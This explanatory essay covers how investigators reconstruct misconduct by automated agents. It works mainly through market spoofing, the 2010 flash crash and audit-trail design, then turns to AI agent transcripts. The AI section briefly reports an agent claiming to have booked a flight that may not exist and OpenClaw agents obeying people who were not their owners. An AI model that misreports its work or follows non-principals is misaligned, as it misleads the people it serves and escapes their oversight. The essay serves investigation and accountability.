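# Reconstructing misconduct by automated agents after the fact: from trading algorithms to AI agents

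## What does an investigator of automated conduct have to establish?

Computer programs trade shares, write software and send messages, often with nobody watching each step. When a program does something it should not have done, investigators use stored records to reconstruct the sequence of actions and their causes. Financial regulators have been doing this the longest. Most trading has run through machines for years, and after episodes such as the crash of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, records were the only way to find out what had happened. Investigators of AI agents, which are language models that act through software, have only recently begun to do the same.

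### A small order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use electronic order books, according to *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015). An order book is an exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell that have not yet traded, with their prices and quantities. Here is an invented example for one company's shares.

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
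|---|---|---|
| $10.05 | 500 | |
| $10.04 | 400 | |
| $10.03 | 300 | |
| $10.02 | 300 | |
| $10.00 | | 300 |
| $9.99 | | 300 |
| $9.98 | | 400 |
| $9.97 | | 500 |

Every entry consists of limit orders, which are instructions to buy at a stated price or lower, or to sell at a stated price or higher. The highest price anyone will pay, $10.00, is the best bid, and the lowest price anyone will accept, $10.02, is the best offer, or "ask". The gap between them is the spread, and their midpoint, $10.01, is roughly what people mean by "the price" at a given instant.

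A limit order waits until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. If only 300 shares are offered at $10.02 and the next offers are at $10.03, a market order to buy 400 shares gets 300 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.03, and the best offer is then $10.03. Among orders at the same price, the exchange fills the earliest first, under the rule that *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) calls price-time priority.

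Khomyn and Putniņš (2021) report in *Algos gone wild* that 97% of US stock orders are cancelled before they trade, and they attribute most of this to ordinary market making. A market maker quotes both a buying price and a selling price. When news changes what the share is worth, the firm has to replace both quotes quickly, or a faster trader will trade with it at the old price. By 2018 the average US stock traded on about ten exchanges, so one piece of news could lead to ten rounds of cancellations and perhaps a single trade.

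A trading algorithm is a program that decides whether, when and at what price to send, change or cancel orders. In high-frequency trading, the fastest kind, firms place their computers beside the exchange's, hold positions very briefly, and send many orders for each one that trades. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) timed the races in which such firms compete to trade against an outdated quote or cancel it. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. For companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, each company's stock had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

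### An order that never trades

Suppose that, of the 300 shares wanted at $10.00, an earlier buyer ordered the first 100 and Firm A ordered the other 200. Firm A could buy its shares immediately at $10.02, but it would rather buy them at $10.00. So it sends three sell orders of 1,500 shares each, at $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05. The sell side of the book grows from 1,500 shares to 6,000, while the buy side stays at 1,500.

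The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, described a typical display of orders in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). The exchange shows other traders the combined quantity at each of the ten best prices on either side, so they usually cannot tell whether the extra 4,500 shares come from one firm or from forty. The CFTC wrote that many traders compare the two sides and expect the price to fall when sellers heavily outnumber buyers, and that many use programs to make the comparison. This expectation has some basis. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) notes that the midpoint is more likely to rise when there is more volume on the bid side than on the ask side. Likewise, a heavy sell side makes a fall more likely.

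Suppose the programs react. Someone who had been waiting for a better moment to sell 300 shares sends a market order. The first 100 shares go to the earlier buyer and the next 200 to Firm A, at $10.00. The best bid drops to $9.99. Another seller cuts its offer from $10.02 to $10.01, which leaves the midpoint at $10.00, a cent lower than before. Firm A then cancels all 4,500 shares. Their fill rate, the share of the quantity ordered that trades before cancellation, is zero, but they moved the price. Firm A has saved only four dollars, but a program can repeat this all day.

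Firm A would have sold only after a buyer had taken the 300 shares at $10.02 and then the 300 older ones at $10.03. Placement matters because the shares ahead of an order make it less likely to trade. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) reports that spoofers rarely put their deceptive orders at the best price, because any program looking for a discount on a large trade might fill them. They place the orders deeper in the book, looking for the distance that moves the price most with the least risk of a trade.

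This has an awkward consequence for anyone trying to measure the effect. The classic measure of imbalance uses only the volume at the best bid, $V^b$, and at the best ask, $V^a$:

$$I = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a}$$

In the example, this measure equals (300 − 300)/600, or zero, both before and after Firm A's sell orders arrive, so it does not reflect them. Fabre and Challet also describe a broader measure, proposed by Tao and colleagues in 2022, which gives a weight to each of several price levels. With equal weights, it is the buyers' share of all the volume, and it falls from 1,500/3,000 = 0.5 to 1,500/7,500 = 0.2 when the orders arrive. The weights that Tao and colleagues estimated from data did not shrink with distance from the best price, so a distant order may well move the price more than a near one.

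Studies differ on where in the order book to look for manipulation. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) lists as a key indicator orders that sit close to the best price, so that they look executable, and disappear just before they would fill. Manipulative orders could also sit deeper in the book, where an investigator whose data cover only the best bid and offer would miss them.

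If Firm A never meant to sell, it was spoofing, which US law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the CFTC, explains how the agency interprets those words. Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places several large orders at successive prices on one side of the book, as Firm A did. But the table and the arithmetic would be the same if Firm A had meant to sell and then changed its mind.

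### Events, attribution and intent

An investigator of automated conduct has to establish what happened (events), who or what did it (attribution), and what it was for (intent). The investigator can answer one of these questions completely and still be unable to answer the others.

Suppose the records of the Firm A episode show the sell orders arriving at 10:15:00.000, the stranger's market order four milliseconds later, and the cancellations five milliseconds after that. This sequence is correct only if the clocks agree closely enough. If two machines recorded the times, and the clock that stamped the market order ran five milliseconds ahead of the other, then the stranger sold before Firm A's orders arrived, and those orders cannot have caused the sale.

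What an investigator can establish also depends on which records are available. Ordinary order-book data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. To study races between trading firms, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill therefore used the messages that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange, 2.2 billion of them over 43 trading days in 2015, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The omission matters in other investigations too, because an order whose owner tried to cancel it a few microseconds too late looks, in the order book alone, like one the owner was happy to fill.

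Even if the clocks agree and the messages are complete, "Firm A" is still only a label, and at this stage a regulator may have only a code. The main US record of orders in shares and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail, no longer has to collect customers' names, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, explains in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Regulators can follow one customer's orders across brokers and exchanges, but they then have to ask the brokers who the customer is. Even a name may not identify who was responsible. The bid for 200 shares may have come from one program at the firm and the 4,500 shares for sale from another, on a different desk, with neither program having any information about the other. In that case no single actor carried out the scheme that the sequence seems to show.

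A trader who ran a single program may admit to every order but explain that a client wanted to sell 4,500 shares and then called it off, and the order data may not contradict this. While the CFTC was drafting its guidance, two trade associations told it that without a test of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices are "objectively indistinguishable" from prohibited ones. They cited traders who order more than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest. The CFTC declined to add the test because the statute already requires intent to cancel, but said it would consider the market context and the person's pattern of trading, including how the orders were filled.

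Effects are also a poor guide to purpose across large numbers of orders. Fabre and Challet ran their model over several days of limit orders in cryptocurrency markets and found that 31% of the large ones could have spoofed the market. That figure measures the orders' potential effect on the price, so it doesn't show what share of large orders were fraudulent.

Good evidence of intent can leave open what a program did. A message in which a trader asks a programmer for orders that will never fill is strong evidence of purpose, but the investigator would still have to find out whether the program ever ran and whether it placed the suspicious orders.

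### The same questions about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Software around the model gives it a task. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which is a single action through software, such as running a command or sending a message. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, called the chain of thought. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including inputs, tool calls, results and whatever reasoning the operator kept. Developers already have products for inspecting transcripts. For example, the dashboard described in OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation displays the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step.

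A transcript can tell an investigator more than a row of order data, since it may contain something that reads like a motive, but it can still mislead about what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if a reservation exists in the database.

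Attribution and intent are harder to separate with AI agents than in a market. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. For them, the main difficulty is separating what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended. The agent may have done something other than what the user asked. The instruction may also have come from someone else. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners.

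### Why the inquiry comes afterwards

A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, and about twenty thousand of the races that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill timed would fit into that interval end to end. The volume of data is as much of an obstacle as the speed. According to the SEC, the Consolidated Audit Trail took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is roughly 600 billion per trading day, while the plan that the SEC approved in 2016 allowed for 58 billion a day. Firms report each day's events by the next morning, regulators can see the raw data a day later, and the corrected version, which links the stages of each order, is due six days after the trade. That timetable may change. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in August 2026 that the agency would rescind the 2012 rule that created the trail (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces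 overhaul, Atkins says*).

Faster data would not remove the delay entirely, because an investigator cannot detect misconduct from an order when it is placed. An order to sell 1,500 shares at $10.03 is the same message whether or not the trader hopes to sell. The cancellation, the purchase on the other side of the book and the repetition of both might distinguish the two cases, but they all come later.

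AI agents act more slowly than trading algorithms, but people leave them alone for longer. In February 2026, Digital Watch reported on a study of millions of interactions with Anthropic's models in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. In the longest sessions, users let the company's coding agent work for more than forty minutes without stepping in. Experienced users approved its actions automatically more often, although they also interrupted more often when something looked odd. A person who approves actions in advance learns what the agent did from the transcript, or not at all.

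An investigator also cannot count on rerunning the agent to reproduce what it did. With a conventional program, the same code and data will often reproduce the original behaviour. Gruber and Hilgert warn that an agent given identical inputs may not produce identical traces, because the model, its environment and the accumulated context all influence which tool it uses next. If the record of the original run has a gap, a second run may therefore show events that did not happen in the first.

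## How was the flash crash of 2010 reconstructed, and why do the accounts differ?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down on news of the European debt crisis when they fell more than 5% further in a few minutes. Most had recovered by 3:00 p.m. (times are New York time unless Chicago time is stated), and no news explained the fall or the rebound. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

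Futures prices had collapsed along with share prices, so staff of the CFTC and the SEC investigated together. Twelve days after the crash they published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which set out six working hypotheses but reached no conclusion about the cause. The staff had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but could not rule these out. They warned that the collection of trading data was "neither standardized nor fully automated", and that further data might substantially change their findings.

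### From thousands of accounts to one seller

The futures half of the inquiry was easier because one exchange's records covered all the trading. It centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A fund manager who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, so that a gain on the futures offsets a loss on the shares.

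Between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m., about 250 firms handled E-mini trades for thousands of accounts. CFTC staff focused on the ten accounts with the largest long positions, which gain when the price rises, and the ten with the largest short positions, which gain when it falls. Most of these traders both bought and sold, but one only sold, from about 2:32 to about 2:51, and its sales averaged 9% of the volume traded in that time. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chair, described this trader to a House subcommittee on 11 May, five days after the crash, but did not name it because the law generally forbids the agency to disclose such details.

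Ranking accounts by position is a sensible way to find whoever bought or sold the most, but it misses a trader who filled the order book with offers and then cancelled them, because cancelled orders don't change a position.

Share trading was much harder to reconstruct, because shares trade on many exchanges and private venues at the same time. Gregg Berman of the SEC explained the problem at a meeting on 24 May, recorded in *Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues* (2010). Staff had started with the public record of trades and best quotes, which came in three databases with different formats. To see the orders waiting behind those quotes, they would have to rebuild each exchange's order book from its messages and, in his words, "pretend to be an exchange for the day". The exchanges' audit trails showed what type of order had led to a trade but identified only the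 broker. To identify the customer, staff had to ask each broker for more records, known as blue sheets, in which the same hedge fund could appear under five different names.

The timestamps were also unreliable. They went down to the millisecond, but Berman said that an event stamped one millisecond before another had not necessarily happened first. Staff therefore grouped events by the second, which hid the false ordering but created new errors. Some trades seemed to have ignored a better price elsewhere only because the trade and the better price fell on either side of a one-second boundary.

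Maureen O'Hara, a finance professor at Cornell, asked whether anyone had looked at cancelled orders. Berman said nobody had yet done so for shares. Andrei Kirilenko, speaking for the CFTC, said its staff could rebuild the E-mini order book and were looking at who had cancelled which orders. By then the CFTC had gone through 25 gigabytes of trade data in 307,000 files and had used its legal powers to demand information from more than 40 traders. The SEC was due to propose the Consolidated Audit Trail two days later.

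### The official account

Staff released their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary. The trader who had only sold was a mutual fund company. The staff did not name it, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

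It gave the job to a program that followed one rule. In each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute:

$$q_t = 0.09 \times V_{t-1}$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of contracts to sell in minute $t$, and $V_{t-1}$ is the market's volume in the minute before. The rule does not depend on price and sets no time limit. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 4,500. If volume doubled because traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 9,000. In an earlier large sale, the same company had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

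There were few buyers to meet it. By 2:30 the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, building a combined position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, and the price fell about 3%. Meanwhile, arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, carried the fall into the stock market by buying the cheaper futures in Chicago and selling shares in New York. They often sold SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share.

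Then the high-frequency traders began selling to one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

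Many individual shares fell further after that. The staff learned why mainly from interviews, because order data don't record traders' reasons. Firms that normally quote prices had programs that paused automatically after large price moves, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. Some wondered whether the price data were wrong. Others feared that the exchanges would later cancel their trades, or that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Once these firms stopped quoting, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that firms post only to satisfy a duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them.

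CME rejected the emphasis on one seller. The exchange said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the orders were legitimate hedging, in a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). A stronger objection comes from the staff's own figures, which show that the program sold faster while the price was recovering than while it was falling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when the price was near its lowest, at roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, at roughly 6,700 a minute, while the price was rising. The amount of selling therefore cannot explain the crash without the disappearance of buyers, which the staff described in detail but headlines about a rogue algorithm left out. When the staff report was published, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

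### Three studies with different records

In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and two other economists later used confidential CFTC data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts for every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They picked out accounts that traded often but never built up a large position in one direction, and divided these into High Frequency Traders and a slower group, Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so an account that stopped behaving like a market maker on 6 May still counted as one.

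High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The researchers then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. During the crash, this relationship changed for Market Makers but stayed the same as before for High Frequency Traders.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) used audit-trail data for the same market and concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The findings of the two versions can both be true, because a program that habitually sells just as the price starts to fall may do little harm on a quiet day and a lot when there are hardly any buyers, without changing its behaviour. The paper does not independently confirm the official account, because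 the staff had based part of their E-mini narrative on its first draft.

Account-level trade data show who bought and sold, but not who withdrew an order before it could trade. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* instead combines trading records from Waddell & Reed, the big seller, with snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds. The trading records helped with a narrow factual dispute. Nanex, a company that sells market data, had argued that Waddell & Reed never sent orders designed to trade at once, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were designed to do so.

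Menkveld and Yueshen's main argument was that arbitrage between Chicago and New York broke down. Normally, when someone sells heavily in Chicago, arbitrageurs buy there and sell in New York, so buyers in both cities absorb the selling. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago and gets a terrible price. They estimated that arbitrage broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before trading stopped, and did not recover until about 2:53:33. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of them compared such a breakdown to the mild waves that arrive before an earthquake's destructive ones. In the published paper, they call their evidence "suggestive".

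Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used Nasdaq's messages for SPY and every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini book, timed to the millisecond, but they had no information about individual accounts. On a normal day, orders for SPY in New York shift a few milliseconds after a price change in Chicago. On 6 May this pattern continued until the five-second stop, then disappeared for about eight minutes. Traders in New York were therefore still reacting to Chicago during the minute when, by Menkveld and Yueshen's estimate, arbitrage had already failed. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that arbitrageurs saw the gap between the markets but had reached their risk limits after several minutes of buying futures at one exchange and selling shares at another. Checking this would require the firms' own records.

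Aldrich and colleagues were also the first to report that, from 2:42:45, some off-exchange trades in SPY reached the public price feed later and later. Rules at the time allowed firms 90 seconds to report such trades, so for three and a half minutes the feed mixed current prices with unlabelled old ones. The resulting price jumps may have caused some programs to stop trading, or firms may have fallen behind with their reporting because trading was so fast. Aldrich and colleagues left this question open. The staff did not think that delays in market data were the main cause, but they found that doubts about the data had influenced traders.

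Aldrich and colleagues built a small simulation to test whether the official account was possible. Two fast traders sell whenever the price has dropped by two steps and buy whenever it has risen by two, while a third participant represents everyone else. When the third participant made 80% of the moves, the simulated market never crashed. At 50%, it crashed in 53% of runs, and adding a seller like Waddell & Reed raised this to 68%. The simulation shows that a large sale can make a crash more likely in a market with few ordinary traders. But the fast traders crash the market because their rule makes them chase falling prices, and Aldrich and colleagues say they did not intend the rule as an accurate description of real firms.

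### Did layered sell orders help cause the crash?

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. Fortune (2015) noted that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the flash crash. Sarao had used a program that kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best price and cancelled nearly all of them. In its lawsuit, the CFTC (2015) alleged that these orders made up as much as 40% of all sell orders in the book on some days, that they pushed the price down, and that the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off.

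According to the criminal complaint, which the website BrokeAndBroker posted as *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the program ran on 6 May from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. That is 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. New York time, which the other accounts use. While the program ran, its orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side, and the price fell by 3.61%. The table below combines the times from the complaint, the staff's findings and the academic studies.

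| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:17 p.m. | Sarao's layering program starts |
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's sell program starts |
| 2:40 | Sarao's layering program stops |
| 2:41 | The steepest fall begins |
| 2:42:45 | Late trade reports start to mix with current SPY prices |
| 2:44:27 | Arbitrage between Chicago and New York breaks down |
| 2:45:28 | CME stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
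| 2:51 | Waddell & Reed's sell program finishes |
| 2:53:33 | Arbitrage between Chicago and New York recovers |

The layered orders were gone a minute before the crash. If they had been holding the price down, it should have risen after they were removed, as the CFTC said it typically did. Instead, the E-mini lost another 5% in under five minutes.

The heavy sell side may instead have contributed indirectly, by discouraging buyers for more than two hours, so that little demand was left to absorb Waddell & Reed's orders when they arrived. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor who gave expert evidence for the CFTC, took roughly this position. He wrote that the program contributed to the order-book imbalances and market conditions which, according to regulators, preceded the loss of buyers. In a commentary on *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, Steven Lofchie replied that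 everyone who places an order "contributes" to market conditions in this sense, and that coming before the crash is not the same as causing it. He also asked how conduct that had little effect on hundreds of other days could have been decisive on this one. The CFTC (2015) itself said that Sarao used the program on more than 400 trading days.

Aldrich and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They confirmed that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders before the crash, though only at prices some way from the best one, which fits the allegation. For 34 trading days they then estimated

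$$r_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $r_t$ is the price change over five seconds, $d_{t-1}$ is the surplus of sell orders over buy orders in the previous five seconds, and $\varepsilon_t$ is whatever the surplus does not explain. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures how strongly the surplus predicts the next price change. The complaint described a typical layering set-up of 2,400 contracts, spread over the fourth to seventh best selling prices. According to the estimate, this many extra contracts lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. When the researchers left out 6 May, the effect was smaller still and no longer statistically significant.

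Aldrich and colleagues compare this number with the crash's 500 basis points. The comparison is slightly unfair because the orders stayed in the book for hours. But even if the price had fallen by 0.0135 basis points in every five-second interval from 11:17 to 1:40 Chicago time, the total would be about 23 of the 361 basis points that the market lost in that time.

An average over mostly ordinary days could still miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to collapse. A surplus of sell orders that traders ignore on a calm morning might drive away the last few buyers on a bad afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this afterwards, since they cannot rerun the day and do not have the trading programs' code. The same difficulty affects the case against Waddell & Reed, the big seller. Sell orders outnumbered buy orders to a similar degree on several days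 in late April and early May without a crash. The year before 6 May had also seen two single-day sales at least as large as Waddell & Reed's. Neither the layering nor the large sale was enough by itself. The evidence that the sale contributed is much stronger than the evidence for the layering, though, because the sale's orders actually traded and were still arriving while the price collapsed.

### Why a cause is not an offence

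Waddell & Reed comes closest to being the trigger in the official account, but the staff's summary does not accuse it of breaking any rule. The company said it had not intended to disrupt the market, and a CFTC staff member called the timing of its order "unfortunate". Choosing a program that ignored the price looks careless in hindsight, but the order's known purpose was to protect a portfolio, and nothing in the order data contradicts that.

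Sarao's case is the reverse. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so a trader can commit it without moving the price, let alone causing a crash. Prosecutors could therefore prove the offence even if Aldrich and colleagues are right that the crash would have happened without his orders. Even if his orders were necessary for the crash, that would not show he meant to cause it. Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

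Regulators could also act on the mechanism of the crash before they had settled who was to blame. On 10 June 2010, more than three months before the final findings, the SEC approved a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US markets would stop trading it for five minutes.

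## What must a market record contain to trace an order to its source?

On 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of every order in US shares and options. SEC staff were still trying to combine incompatible databases. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. After a long dispute over the system's cost, management and personal data, the SEC now wants to rescind the rule and run the system itself.

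An audit trail is a time-stamped record of every event in an order's life, which investigators can use to reconstruct what happened. Blue sheets, an older record that brokers still provide on request and now send electronically, list only completed trades. In the earlier example, Firm A's blue sheet would show its purchase of 200 shares but not the 4,500 it offered and then cancelled. According to the SEC, the Consolidated Audit Trail is the only source that gives regulators order-level data across markets, and regulators use its records of cancellations to investigate layering and spoofing.

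The audit trail covers shares and listed options but not futures. If the 2010 flash crash happened again, the trail would contain the SPY orders in New York but not the E-mini futures orders in Chicago.

### Five reports of one order

Brokers and exchanges report the start of an order, each transfer from one firm to another, and any trade, change or cancellation. The reports include the order's terms, such as its price, size (including any hidden part), type and special instructions. If Firm A trades through a broker, the reports on its first sell order, for 1,500 shares at $10.03, might look like this, with invented identifiers.

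| Time on the report | Reported by | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:00.018 | Broker | Receives order from customer | Account F5, order B17 |
| 10:15:00.019 | Broker | Sends order to exchange | Order B17, route R44 |
| 10:15:00.000 | Exchange | Receives order | Route R44, order X902 |
| 10:15:00.028 | Broker | Asks exchange to cancel | Order B17 |
| 10:15:00.009 | Exchange | Cancels order | Order X902 |

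The exchange's reports do not include Firm A's account. But the route number R44 appears in both the broker's report of sending the order and the exchange's report of receiving it, so the central database can join the two. B17 connects the broker's reports to one another, and X902 connects the exchange's. The database then gives all five reports the same order identifier. This "daisy chain", as the plan calls it, works through any number of brokers as long as each transfer has a matching identifier at both ends.

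The broker's clock was fast, so the table shows the broker sending the order 19 milliseconds after the exchange received it. An investigator can correct the sequence without knowing how fast the clock was, because the broker must have sent the order before the exchange received it.

Trading firms complain that reporting both ends of each transfer is wasteful. The principal traders' group of the Futures Industry Association has asked the SEC to stop requiring brokers to report the orders and cancellations they send to exchanges, since the exchanges report them too. That would save money, but regulators could no longer compare the two reports. If a broker reports sending an order that no exchange reports receiving, one of them has made a mistake that nobody would notice from a single report.

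Some records of an order's path are already incomplete. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one larger "representative" order and trade that instead. If the broker's software does not directly connect the customers' orders with the larger one, the broker need not report the link until 2028. Market makers' spoken quotes on exchange floors are exempt from reporting until July 2030. A firm can also attach an instruction to its connection with an exchange, which then applies to every order sent that way. Since January 2026 only the recipient has to report such settings, so the sender's record of an order can leave out an instruction that determined how the order was handled.

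### How accurate do the clocks have to be?

Identifiers put events in sequence only when they belong to the same order. To compare two unrelated orders, an investigator has to rely on clocks. Suppose that two firms stamp events at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, and that their clocks may be wrong by up to $e_1$ and $e_2$ in either direction. The real gap between the events then lies within these limits:

$$(t_2 - t_1) - (e_1 + e_2) \;\le\; \text{real gap} \;\le\; (t_2 - t_1) + (e_1 + e_2)$$

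If each of two clocks may be up to 50 milliseconds fast or slow and their timestamps are 60 milliseconds apart, the real gap between the events is anywhere from −40 to 160 milliseconds. A negative gap means the event with the later timestamp happened first. The investigator can be sure of the order only when the timestamps are more than 100 milliseconds apart.

Under the current plan, US brokers must keep their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds, and exchanges must keep theirs accurate to within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). The European Union set the same 100-microsecond limit for high-frequency trading firms in standards that took effect in January 2018 with MiFID II, its main law on financial markets.

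| Whose clocks | Largest permitted error | Two such clocks can order events more than |
|---|---|---|
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds apart |
| US brokers, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds apart |
| US brokers, manual orders | 1 second | 2 seconds apart |
| EU high-frequency firms | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds apart |
| EU firms, most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds apart |
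| EU firms, trading by voice | 1 second | 2 seconds apart |

The US limit for brokers is thus 500 times looser than the European one for the fastest firms. The SEC's latest proposal would leave the US limit at 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), but firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the logs for three years. Even the strictest limit is too loose to show who moved first in the races that Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill timed in London. Those races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and clocks that meet the limit can separate only events at least 200 microseconds apart.

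The problem mostly disappears within one exchange. Orders for a given share go to one matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. It handles messages one at a time, so its sequence is reliable even if its clock is wrong. In the example, the stranger's market order reached the exchange four milliseconds after Firm A's sell orders, and the matching engine's records would show that it arrived after them. They would not show whether the stranger sold because of those orders. The stranger's program might have decided to sell ten milliseconds earlier, and the only record of that decision would have a broker's time stamp that could be off by 50 milliseconds.

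### From an account to a person

Account F5 is the broker's own label. If Firm A also uses a second broker, that broker has a different label for it, so regulators need an identifier that stays the same across brokers. They also want one that does not require them to store social security numbers.

The audit trail creates a customer identifier in two steps, as the SEC describes. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated part of the system, which then converts the code into the identifier. Two brokers that start from the same number produce the same code, so the customer has the same identifier at both. Regulators can then find every account with that identifier.

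The method works less well for foreigners, who may give a passport number to one broker and a different official number to another. The SEC acknowledges that such a customer might receive several identifiers, which would make it harder to see all of that person's trading. Someone could exploit this gap by placing deceptive orders through one account and profiting through another.

To get the customer's name, regulators have to write to the broker or use the blue-sheet system, where firms normally have ten business days to answer. Blue sheets do not include the audit trail's customer identifiers or account labels, so they are awkward to match with orders in the audit trail. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), whose members include brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, proposed a replacement that would let regulators request a customer's details by sending an account label. The SEC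 agrees that such a system could help and has urged the industry to build one.

### Labels for programs and their operators

A name in an order record may not identify the program that sent the order. The SEC's list of order terms that firms must report does not include an identifier for the program. In Europe, MiFID II requires exchanges to record the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. A firm must give each algorithm its own code, use that code consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm.

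Futures exchanges instead identify the people responsible for orders. Every order message to CME carries an operator identifier, called a Tag 50 after its message field. It identifies the person entering the orders if trading is manual, or the person or team running the system if it is automated. Another field shows whether a person or a program generated the message.

If separate programs placed Firm A's bid and its sell orders, the US audit trail could show that both sets of orders belonged to one customer. European records would also distinguish the two programs, and CME's labels would show whether the same team ran them. These details would help an investigator, because two programs run by one team suggest coordination more strongly than two that merely belong to the same company. In Europe, however, each exchange keeps its own order records and gives them to the authorities on request,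 so nobody routinely combines orders from different exchanges as the US database does.

All these labels depend on firms reporting honestly and carefully. The code that identifies an algorithm lets an investigator collect everything that program did, but it doesn't describe the program's rules.

### The proposal to open up source code

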